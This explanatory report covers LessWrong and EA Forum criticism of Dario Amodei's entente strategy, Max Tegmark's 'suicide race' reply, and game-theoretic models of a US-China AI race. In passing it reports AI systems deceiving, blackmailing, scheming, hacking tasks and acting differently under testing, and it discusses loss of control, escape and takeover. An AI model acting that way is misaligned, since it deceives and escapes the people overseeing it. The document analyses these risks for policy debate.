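# LessWrong and EA Forum criticism of Dario Amodei's case for a democratic lead in AI, 2024–2026

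## October 2024: Amodei's proposal for a democratic lead in AI

Since October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies must develop very powerful AI before China and other authoritarian states do, largely by denying China advanced computer chips. Many people who share his fear that AI could cause a catastrophe think this strategy makes one more likely because it encourages a race. They have argued this mostly on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum and on related blogs. Amodei's defenders there reply that if no agreement to slow down is achievable, the best remaining goal is a lead for the more trustworthy side.

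### Anthropic and the forums

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and was vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before he and his sister Daniela co-founded Anthropic in 2021, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. When Amodei appeared in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, his host immediately raised the cynic's view that the talk of a mission was all marketing. That suspicion recurs in much of the later dispute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted Anthropic's systems among the most advanced in the world and Amodei among the AI executives most vocal about risk. This combination makes his views on China matter to people who worry about AI.

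LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started in 2009. It is the centre of the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and researchers, many of whom work on or worry about AI risk. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The two groups overlap, and Amodei is familiar with them. In the essay that began the dispute, he mentions that he was an early donor to GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism.

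Forum users disagree about racing. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who posts on LessWrong, later wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. People in one camp believe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is inevitable, so their own side should build it, and do so safely.

### Why a race looked dangerous

The older worry starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Engineers train a modern model and then find out how it behaves, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared this process to growing something rather than building it. Among the behaviours already seen in AI systems, he listed deception, blackmail, scheming, and cheating on tasks by hacking the surrounding software. Testing does not reliably catch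 such traits, since models can behave differently in different circumstances.

A failure of alignment is a nuisance in a weak AI system, but in a strong enough one it could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Amodei takes this risk seriously, and thinks that sufficiently capable AI would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if for some reason it chose to. But he rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. Many people on LessWrong think misalignment is much more likely than he does, and that difference explains much of the disagreement about China.

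Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster and take less care because others may get there first. Suppose two laboratories are each a month away from finishing a system, and each would like three more months to test it. If only one waits, the other takes the lead, so neither waits, although both might prefer that both did. In most industries the result is a bad product and a recall. People on the forums feared a misaligned AI system that could not be recalled. It would then matter little which laboratory or country was ahead, because the system would not serve the people who built it.

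One obvious way for governments to affect such a race is to control access to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the pattern that models get predictably better as developers add compute and training tasks. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Chips are easier to control than ideas, which can be emailed across a border, because very few companies know how to make chips and customs officers can stop shipments at least some of the time.

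### What Amodei means by powerful AI

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* on his website. Most of its roughly 14,000 words are about medicine, mental health, poverty and work rather than a democratic lead in AI. Amodei wrote it partly to correct the impression that he was a "doomer". He wanted to describe a good outcome because he thought fear alone would not motivate people for long.

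The forums usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Amodei finds that term imprecise and loaded with hype. He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, with text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a sensible employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

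He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sees AI as a geopolitical issue because a state with more chips would have more of these geniuses, and it could use them to develop weapons as easily as to research cancer. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though possibly much later. He repeated the definition in his January 2026 essay.

### The entente strategy

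The fourth part, "Peace and governance", is less optimistic. Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, given some effort, but he sees no comparable tendency towards democracy or peace. He argues that AI can help either side in a conflict, and that it seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance, both major tools of autocrats, much more effective. He recalls that American policymakers wrongly expected free trade to liberalise China, and that many people wrongly expected the internet to favour democracy.

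Amodei concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both because authoritarian states could otherwise overpower them and because a strong democratic side could prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. His "current guess" at the best way to achieve this is what he calls an entente strategy. An entente is an understanding between states that is looser than a formal alliance, like the one between Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

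A coalition of democracies begins by securing its supply chain. AI chips depend on a handful of firms, including Nvidia in the United States, which designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds machines that TSMC needs. All three are in democracies, so the coalition starts from a strong position, but a blockade or a war over Taiwan would cut off its own progress as well.

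The coalition also scales quickly, meaning its companies train bigger models on more chips as fast as they can. Much of the later criticism is about this rapid scaling, which Anthropic's business also depends on. Amodei knows how that can look. Near the start of the essay, he writes that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they dwell on the benefits of AI, and that spending too much time "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

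Meanwhile, the coalition would block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The United States had already begun to do this, with controls on chip-making equipment for China starting in 2019 and controls on AI chips in 2022, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Delay would be enough for Amodei's purpose, since he asks for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one".

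The coalition would then use that advantage as both a stick and a carrot. Amodei's stick is "robust military superiority", but he does not describe the weapons or say how large a lead they would require. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which other countries would receive in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. By his account, those benefits include fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five or ten years and, in a dream scenario, economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

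Using cures and growth as a carrot is in tension with the rest of the essay. In the part on poverty, Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He does not say what happens to sick people in a country whose government rejects the bargain.

Under Amodei's proposal, countries that hold out become isolated as more accept the terms. Eventually even the worst adversaries find it better to accept the same terms as everyone else, because they receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy if they stop competing with the democracies. Amodei hopes this will lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had won for good seemed most believable.

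Amodei names China shortly before these steps, where he writes of a coming second Cold War with "a resurgent authoritarian bloc", but not in the steps themselves. Readers took the plan to be about China because of that earlier mention and because no other authoritarian state was near the front in AI.

Amodei also hopes that once democracies control the most powerful AI, they can supply people in autocracies with information and AI services that their governments have no technical means to block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He thinks democracies would probably not need to spread propaganda, because free information tends to undermine authoritarian rule by itself. He may be right, but an official in Beijing would read the passage as a plan to gain military superiority over his government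 and then equip its citizens to oppose it.

### What the plan takes for granted

Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, but that people can do a lot to change the risks. If he is right, the remaining questions are who develops the technology first and how carefully. His section on peace and governance does not discuss an agreement with China to slow down, so it is unclear whether he thought such an agreement impossible, undesirable or outside his subject.

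Amodei's proposal also depends on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one, which is harder if he is right about the pace of AI progress. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics will limit the effect. He therefore doesn't expect, as some people do, that a powerful AI will improve itself so fast that it transforms the world within days. A slower pace makes the plan less urgent, but it also means that a rival a year behind might stay only a year behind and remain able to defend itself. The coalition would then have to rely on diplomacy and the appeal of its growing membership. Amodei says only that the democracies "may be able" to make their advantage durable, and that success would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure.

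Above all, Amodei assumes that alignment goes well enough, and he is open about this. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right. When he lists the things that will limit AI, he remarks that an aligned system would not want to break laws or harm people, while with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The assumption is harmless in the chapters on medicine, because one can ask what a machine that finds cures would be worth without explaining how to make it safe. It is a problem for a strategy, because the strategy's steps change the odds that alignment succeeds. Scaling quickly leaves researchers less time for the safety work that the strategy depends on.

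Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly AI newsletter also appears on LessWrong, objected that Amodei's essay took the alignment of powerful AI for granted. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #86: Just Think of the Potential*, liked the essay a lot overall but wrote that Amodei "assumes a can opener", a reference to an old joke about an economist stranded on an island with tinned food who proposes to begin by assuming one. He found the assumption strangest in the pages on governance. He argued that how people had aligned powerful AI, and therefore who had done it, would largely determine whether the resulting world was democratic, so democracy could not be discussed separately from alignment. He also thought that by default nobody would solve alignment in time.

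A commenter under his post defended Amodei, arguing that the essay assumes that AI is aligned, and that a properly aligned AI would itself refuse when the market pushed it to move faster than society wanted. This reading makes the essay consistent, but it is less help to a government that has to decide how fast to go before anyone knows whether alignment will work.

Amodei ends his essay with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a free and generous society beats the emperor of a brutal one at the emperor's own game. He takes the story to show that the free society's values win. Mowshowitz replied that a superintelligent machine tricks and coerces the man into playing, then uses his victory to overturn the empire, which would mean that the humans on the winning side were never really in charge.

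### RAND, Aschenbrenner and the nuclear precedent

In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research organisation, that sets out roughly the strategy he describes. RAND seems never to have published a paper under that title. Forum users therefore could not examine whatever the fuller version contained about timing, safety or Chinese reactions, and argued instead over about three paragraphs by Amodei.

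RAND's later publications do not, taken together, endorse the proposal. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies the United States might follow. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's account of a policy exercise about the arrival of AGI, uses the word "entente" in roughly the opposite sense. Participants who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China recommended that the United States speed up its own work or counter China's. Participants who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente. Given the same scenario, the two groups disagreed about which danger was worse, as did the two sides on the forums.

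The case for a democratic lead was already familiar on the forums. On June 4, 2024, as Lawfare reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI smarter than people, and he predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence soon after. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he argued that even a modest lead could be decisive. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed, by his figures, between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He reasoned that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, might be just as decisive. The *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*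 on the EA Forum highlighted the political fear behind this argument, that a Chinese victory might make possible a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

Aschenbrenner put less faith in chip controls than Amodei did. He thought China could already make good enough chips, could build power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal the key algorithms from American laboratories because their security was poor. He therefore wanted strict security at the laboratories.

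Amodei's 2024 essay sought a lead so that democracies could set the terms. Aschenbrenner also wanted one for the sake of safety, an argument absent from that essay. A country with a large enough lead could spend time on safety without being overtaken. With a two-year lead, the United States might pause for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to aligning it, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep racing. This reverses the usual complaint about racing, because it treats a large lead as the way to avoid a tight race. The argument works only if the other side does not respond by closing the gap, and if the leader actually slows down to use its lead for safety.

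Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. He preferred the nuclear precedent, in which the United States offered help with peaceful technology in return for a ban on the spread of weapons, backed by American military power. A month later, in *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI in a similar spirit. He took the title from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations in December 1953.

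Three writers had thus used the same analogy within five months, but it fits Amodei's proposal poorly in one respect. He wants his version to persuade the main rival to give up competing, which the nuclear bargain never did. That bargain restrained countries that had no weapons yet, and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, four years before Eisenhower's speech.

### What readers asked

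Unlike Aschenbrenner, a former employee who was raising money for an investment fund when he made the argument, Amodei ran one of the laboratories in the race, and many on the forums had thought of his as the careful one. Tegmark (2024) replied within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars*, that the plan would start a "suicide race", in which every side loses if anyone reaches the finish.

Several readers asked whether the plan would speed up the race it was meant to win. Mowshowitz wrote that its first problem was how its targets would respond when they learned of it, and Amodei had published it online. Mowshowitz also passed on a question from the researcher Haydn Belfield about what authoritarian governments would do if they faced strategic inferiority, especially when the other side had said it meant to make that inferiority permanent or force their elites from power. They might invest heavily in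 AI, steal what they could not build, or do something rasher while they still had the chance. But if China's leaders were going to pursue powerful AI at full speed anyway, an essay by an American executive would change little.

Readers also asked about alternatives, the most obvious being a verified slowdown, an agreement to slow or stop AI development in which each party can check that the others comply. A LessWrong user called Akash favoured trying for something like this, but pressed Tegmark on what should happen if it failed. He raised the case where strong evidence emerged that China would not cooperate and was heading for AGI as fast as it could, with worse safety plans than the American ones. As far as Akash could see, the United States would then have to either try to get there first, which is essentially Amodei's plan, or give up and hope that China changed course. Akash did not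 think the evidence in 2024 showed that the world was in that position, and he expected many people to have strong incentives to say that it was.

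## October 2024: Max Tegmark's "suicide race" argument and the replies to it

Max Tegmark's reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars*, appeared on LessWrong on October 13, 2024, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024), a podcast that narrates posts from the site. "Hopium" is slang for hope taken like a drug. Tegmark holds a post at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that in 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote for both the forum and people in American national security, and argued that the entente strategy would harm the United States regardless of its ethics. The debate took place almost entirely in the LessWrong comments. A copy on the EA Forum shows a single comment, in which a reader suggests naming the essay's author.

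### Why both sides would lose

Tegmark reads "scaling quickly", a phrase in Amodei's description of the strategy, as insiders' code for racing to build AGI. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety to finish first. Because nobody knows how to control AGI, he says, whichever side builds it will lose power to it. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser. He takes his moral from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer concludes that the only winning move is not to play.

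Tegmark spent most of the post arguing that AGI was closer than the ability to control it. His argument depended only on which would come first, not on a date. He wrote that ten years earlier, most AI researchers had thought anything as advanced as GPT-4 was decades away, and that by October 2024 forecasters on Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2027. People learned to build flying machines before they could build mechanical birds, and he thought they were likewise learning to build thinking machines without understanding brains. Control, meanwhile, had proved harder than many researchers expected. Tegmark's group at MIT had worked on AI safety since 2017, and from what he knew of the field, he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a way to keep control in time if companies simply went on scaling.

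He also thought that much of what companies called alignment was training language models not to say bad things, rather than training them not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He thought the first AGI would probably be a hybrid of a language model with long-term memory, programming tools and other software, and he considered research on controlling such hybrids too primitive to count as a field.

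Tegmark supports some steps of this argument better than others. He writes that a Western sprint "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that the two together virtually guarantee cut corners, but he offers little evidence for either claim. One commenter asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did, a question that became a separate dispute in 2025.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some later evidence about cutting corners. It describes a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Two safe players earn 1 point each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe play therefore earns more in each round whatever the other player does, but it also builds up a risk of ruin. Once that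 risk can exceed about 13 percent, two players who always choose safety do better overall than two who never do, even though unsafe play still earns more in each round. This is roughly the trap Tegmark describes. But the main result is that falling behind drives the unsafe choices. A leader with a comfortable margin may feel less of that pressure, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a large lead. The game is also less severe than Tegmark's race in one way, because each player's unsafe choices risk only that player's ruin. In a race to AGI, the careful side would also suffer from the careless side's accident.

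### Whether alignment could succeed in time

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish a plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claimed to be keeping such a plan secret from competitors, he would say it was lying. He reasoned that even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control, so it had every reason to share the plan.

The LessWrong user Noosphere89 answered the challenge by proposing to gather or generate large datasets that show human values. The AI would be trained on them before or while it becomes capable, since a system that is already very capable might learn to fool the people who grade it. Noosphere89 added that many approaches to alignment can fail without dooming anyone, because only one has to work.

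Tegmark answered that the plan contained no theorems, no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk. He said society demands such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, even though these don't look for weaknesses in their own safety systems. He also pointed out that talented researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had spent many years studying how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself, without solving the problem. Noosphere89 thought MIRI's failure showed little about anyone else's chances, and that layers of imperfect safeguards could justify high confidence without a proof. To show how ambitious proofs would be, Noosphere89 cited two researchers' bet on whether anyone could use formal proof by 2027 to design three locks that nobody could open illegitimately.

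Another commenter, who had funding to work on alignment full time, wrote that this was "not clearly a suicide race". The commenter proposed making an AI agent check the likely results of any major action against its goals and a set of ethical principles before acting, and constantly reminding it that its job was to be a helpful and cautious assistant. An agent that reliably followed instructions could then help align its more capable successors. The commenter expected most companies to arrive at something similar because it would cost them little, but conceded that having a plan did not justify rushing. In a sane world, they wrote, nobody could launch an autonomous, self-teaching AGI until others had analysed and tested such methods in closed environments.

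This commenter also answered Tegmark's accusation of lying. The work had received little publicity, partly because the commenter had not wanted to speed up the race, and a detailed account of how to align these agents would also explain how to build them. A company could keep a plan secret for the same reason.

All this weakened the case for the word "suicide", which fits a race that is almost certain to be fatal better than one that might be, but it didn't show that alignment would work. Tegmark noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agreed that AI smarter than humans could take over, and differed from him only in predicting that they would not lose control. The disagreement was therefore about the odds of losing control, which nobody could measure.

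### Tool AI

As an alternative to racing for AGI, Tegmark proposed "tool AI", which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples were the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize for its potential to transform medicine, self-driving cars, customised education and existing military systems. He thought tool AI could provide almost everything people were excited about, and that AGI would be worth the wait if it took another couple of decades.

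Under his plan, each country would adopt safety standards for AI like those it already has for drugs and aircraft, strict for dangerous products and light for harmless ones. Companies could sell any tool they had shown to meet the standards. He noted that the accepted failure rate for a jet engine is below one in a million per hour, and for a reactor meltdown below one in a million per year. He wanted AGI developers to provide similar guarantees. Because they couldn't yet do so, they would not be allowed to release AGI. The standards would also restrict development, since an accident at that stage might be enough to lose control. Whoever learned to control AGI could make great profits by selling it, which would give companies a strong reason to work on the problem.

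A user called Gordon liked Tegmark's criticism of the entente but not his proposal for tool AI. Gordon wrote that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. Tegmark's definition depended only on control, so it would include an AI that acted independently as long as somebody could control it in some sense. To Gordon, the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on. The complaint is fair, because a policy that permits only controllable AI is safe by definition, and the hard part is the test regulators would have to use to decide which AI qualifies. Tegmark answered that companies would bear the burden of proof, as they do in aviation and medicine, but this doesn't show that anyone could meet it.

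The test is easier to imagine for a narrow system that predicts protein shapes than for a general assistant, which many people want and companies have strong reasons to sell. A user called Bogdan asked where Tegmark would put o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Nobody could give confident numerical guarantees for it, let alone its successors, so Bogdan wondered whether the West was supposed to abandon that line of research. He thought tool AI was very unlikely to provide most of what AGI would if the standards ruled out language models and agents built from them. Another commenter compared scoring an AI for trustworthiness to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient, and doubted that the numbers would mean anything, unlike the tolerances that engineers can measure in an aircraft or a reactor.

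A user called Tamsin objected that people can use controllable AI to build uncontrollable AI, and that a harmless super-assistant would be "one query away" from writing code that ends the world. Tegmark agreed, and said that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted super-assistants and permit more limited ones. This was a large concession, because his plan was to go "full steam ahead" with tools.

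A commenter called Nathan liked the plan in outline but worried about enforcement. Even if every government stopped large training runs and the construction of big data centres that day, he argued, algorithms and chips would keep improving. He expected that within about ten years a self-improving AI would come within reach of a small private data centre, then a home server, and finally an ordinary personal computer. To prevent this, governments would have to confiscate powerful computers, control the sale of components, block encrypted internet traffic to stop people jointly training a model from many places, and inspect one another's secret military sites. He did not believe they would do all this, however frightened they were.

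Nathan's argument is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, since ten years might be long enough to learn a good deal about controlling AI. It is also a problem for Amodei, because if ordinary computers will eventually be able to run dangerous AI, a coalition's lead over China will not stop everyone else from getting it either.

### What to do if China refuses

Akash asked Tegmark about the possibility that China refuses to cooperate, and described three scenarios. In the first, which Akash thought was the current one, governments are not concerned enough and companies race. In the second, governments become seriously concerned and pursue international coordination. In the third, they are just as concerned, but at least one major power refuses to coordinate. Akash asked what evidence would convince Tegmark that the third scenario had arrived, and whether Tegmark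 would then support an entente strategy.

Tegmark did not name any such evidence. He thought the question mistakenly assumed that the two countries would abstain from AGI only because of a deal, when each would do so alone out of self-interest. He argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains anything by letting a company in its own country build a machine that strips it of power. Once both had stopped uncontrollable AGI at home, they would share an interest in stopping it elsewhere and could jointly pressure smaller countries to adopt the same standards. He called the result a détente. He thought that any government that had not yet acted this way had not understood the payoffs, and he blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he likened to those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

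He gave much the same answer to a user called Nicholas, who thought any alternative would have to satisfy the nationalist forces likely to drive American foreign policy. Those forces were evident in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this another suicide race and accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable.

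If Tegmark is right about self-interest, Akash's third world cannot last, because any power that understood the danger would leave the race. But one commenter pointed out that leaders may think it is in their interest to accept some risk of losing control if the other side would otherwise take over. Either country could also set strict standards for consumer products while its military built AGI in secret. The commenter thought Tegmark's argument could work if each side could trust the other to apply its standards everywhere, but that would require the international cooperation that was supposed to be unnecessary. It could also work if everyone knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, but that was already in dispute.

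In a short exchange further down, one user thought China and the United States would agree to pause if, and only if, each could confirm that the other had paused, which would be much harder than with nuclear weapons. The same user thought leaders would take a safer option if they saw clear evidence that they would otherwise soon die. Another user replied that leaders with such evidence would not need to check on each other, since anyone who expects to die from building an AI won't build it, whatever other countries do. Verification is useful when leaders think the AI might kill them but might also make them dominant.

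Another commenter argued that Tegmark's warnings would make some people race harder. These people expect to be able to build AGI in a sealed laboratory, study it, and release it only if they find a way to control it. The more dangerous AGI sounds, the more they will spend on getting one to study, because they will need to know what their enemies might soon have, unless someone convinces them that it would escape from the laboratory.

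Later writers have usually combined Tegmark's approach with Akash's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recommend that the United States work on AI safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. They do not make the work it does alone depend on cooperation.

### When racing pays

One of the more careful replies under *The Hopium Wars* argued that Tegmark had not shown racing to be irrational, even if his premises were accepted. If the United States were highly confident that China would pursue AGI regardless, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover was very likely.

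An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the United States values its own victory at 1, a Chinese victory at 0.2, a takeover by AI at 0, and both countries holding back at 0.8. If both race, the risk of a takeover is 50 percent, and if there is no takeover, the United States wins 70 percent of the time. Racing against China is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.38. If only one country races, it can take a little more care, so suppose the risk is 40 percent. Holding back while China races is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and racing while China holds back is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

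| Value to the United States | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| United States races | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| United States holds back | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The United States does better to race if China races (0.38, against 0.12 for holding back) and to hold back if China holds back. Mutual restraint is worth more than twice as much as a mutual race. So Tegmark is right that the race is a bad outcome, and his critics are right that an American president who is sure China is racing would race too.

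If the risk is instead 95 percent when both countries race and 80 percent when only China does, racing is worth 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.038 and holding back alone is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The United States should then hold back whatever China does, which is what Tegmark says of the real world. The margin is 0.002, and humanity has at most a one-in-five chance of keeping control unless China stops too.

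This reversal depends on how much danger an American entry adds, not just on how high the risk is. If the risk were 95 percent however many countries raced, racing would still be the better choice, by 0.038 to 0.01, because the United States would face the same danger either way and racing would give it a chance of victory. With these values, joining a race that China is already running is the better choice unless it cuts the chance of keeping control to less than about 26 percent of what it would have been. Joining cuts that chance from 60 to 50 percent in the first case, and from 20 to 5 percent in the second.

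The result also depends heavily on the 0.2 assigned to a Chinese victory. In the first case, the United States should hold back even against a racing China if it values a Chinese victory above about 0.78, and race if it values one below that. People who think any humans who control superintelligence would probably build a decent world will choose a high value, while those who expect permanent tyranny will choose one near zero. The entente strategy depends on the second view, and Amodei holds something like it.

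Uncertainty about China changes the calculation again. Tegmark assumes that China is sure to race if the United States does. On that assumption, and with the first set of numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 38 percent chance that China would too. If China's decision doesn't depend on what the United States does, the chance has to be above 57 percent. The claim that a Western sprint provokes a Chinese one therefore strengthens the case for restraint, but restraint is still risky.

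### Other models of the same game

The phrase "suicide race" was in use before Tegmark's post. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, used it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which compares three games. In the first, an arms race, a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so each player should always build. In the second, the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anybody builds, so nobody should. In the third, if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent risk that everyone loses ten units, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. If the other player abstains, building is worth −1 on average and abstaining is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 and abstaining is worth −10. The best move is therefore to do whatever the other player does.

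Grace's third game is an ordinary arms race when the risk is below 45 percent and a suicide race when it is above 90 percent. Between those levels, each player wants to match the other. Her numbers are as arbitrary as those above, as she acknowledges, since human extinction is much more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme. But the wide middle range appears in most models of this kind, and it is compatible with both Tegmark's position and that of his critics.

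Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one of her cases, AI built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent is racing flat out. Putting everything into safety is still the better choice, because it gets the opponent halfway to a safe system. That result depends on her assumption that the opponent would rarely misuse a victory. If a Chinese win is worth 0.2 to the United States, no amount of shared safety work could raise its value above 0.2, which is less than the 0.38 from racing in the first example.

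In a 2023 article for TIME, she compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he himself would sprint more carefully than Bob. She returned to the subject in an April 2026 post, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, because people kept telling her that the companies were clearly racing. She answered that this doesn't show racing is in their interest, since cities could also race to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing what was inside.

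Two months after Tegmark's post, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described the middle range as a trust dilemma, a term from game theory. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only out of fear that it won't, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better to race even if the other holds back. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Governments can solve a trust dilemma by checking on each other, but Tegmark had hoped to do without such verification.

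Katzke and Futerman derive the danger of racing from the racers' own premise, that the first superintelligence would overpower every other military. If that is true, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the machine would probably have to improve very fast to become decisive before rivals caught up, and control is hardest to keep when AI improves fast. The point about severity is hard to rebut, but the point about likelihood has less force against Amodei, who expects slower progress.

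Katzke and Futerman admit that the risk of extinction deters governments less than one might expect. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards being at China's mercy as no better than extinction, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. They think that verified restraint on both sides would save the United States from having to choose between these risks.

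Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a takeover has to look before a state will stop of its own accord. Two of them work at Tegmark's institute. In their model a state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, in units of the value of a safe victory. W is the winner's advantage, where 1 means that the winner takes everything, and P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

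C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1,

and will pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here B is the speed advantage a racer gains by neglecting safety. It equals 1.5 when the states are fairly certain about what the technology can do.

If two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states will race if a catastrophe seems less than 1.6 times as bad as victory seems good. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If W falls to 0.7 because coming second is less disastrous, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is clearly ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

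Tegmark's claim that self-interest is enough corresponds to the region above the higher threshold. Akash's question about China refusing still needs an answer in the broad region below that threshold. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders' fear of AI has been rising, which would move the world towards restraint. Their model has only two players, who choose once, and it assumes both know the cost of a catastrophe, so it cannot represent US and Chinese leaders who disagree about the danger.

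Greater fear may not be enough if the prize is large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose on average. Waiting is worth little to them because the winner takes nearly everything. Two ways out are to make developers liable for the damage they cause and to share the prize with the losers. Amodei's plan would share the benefits of AI, but only with countries that accept the coalition's terms.

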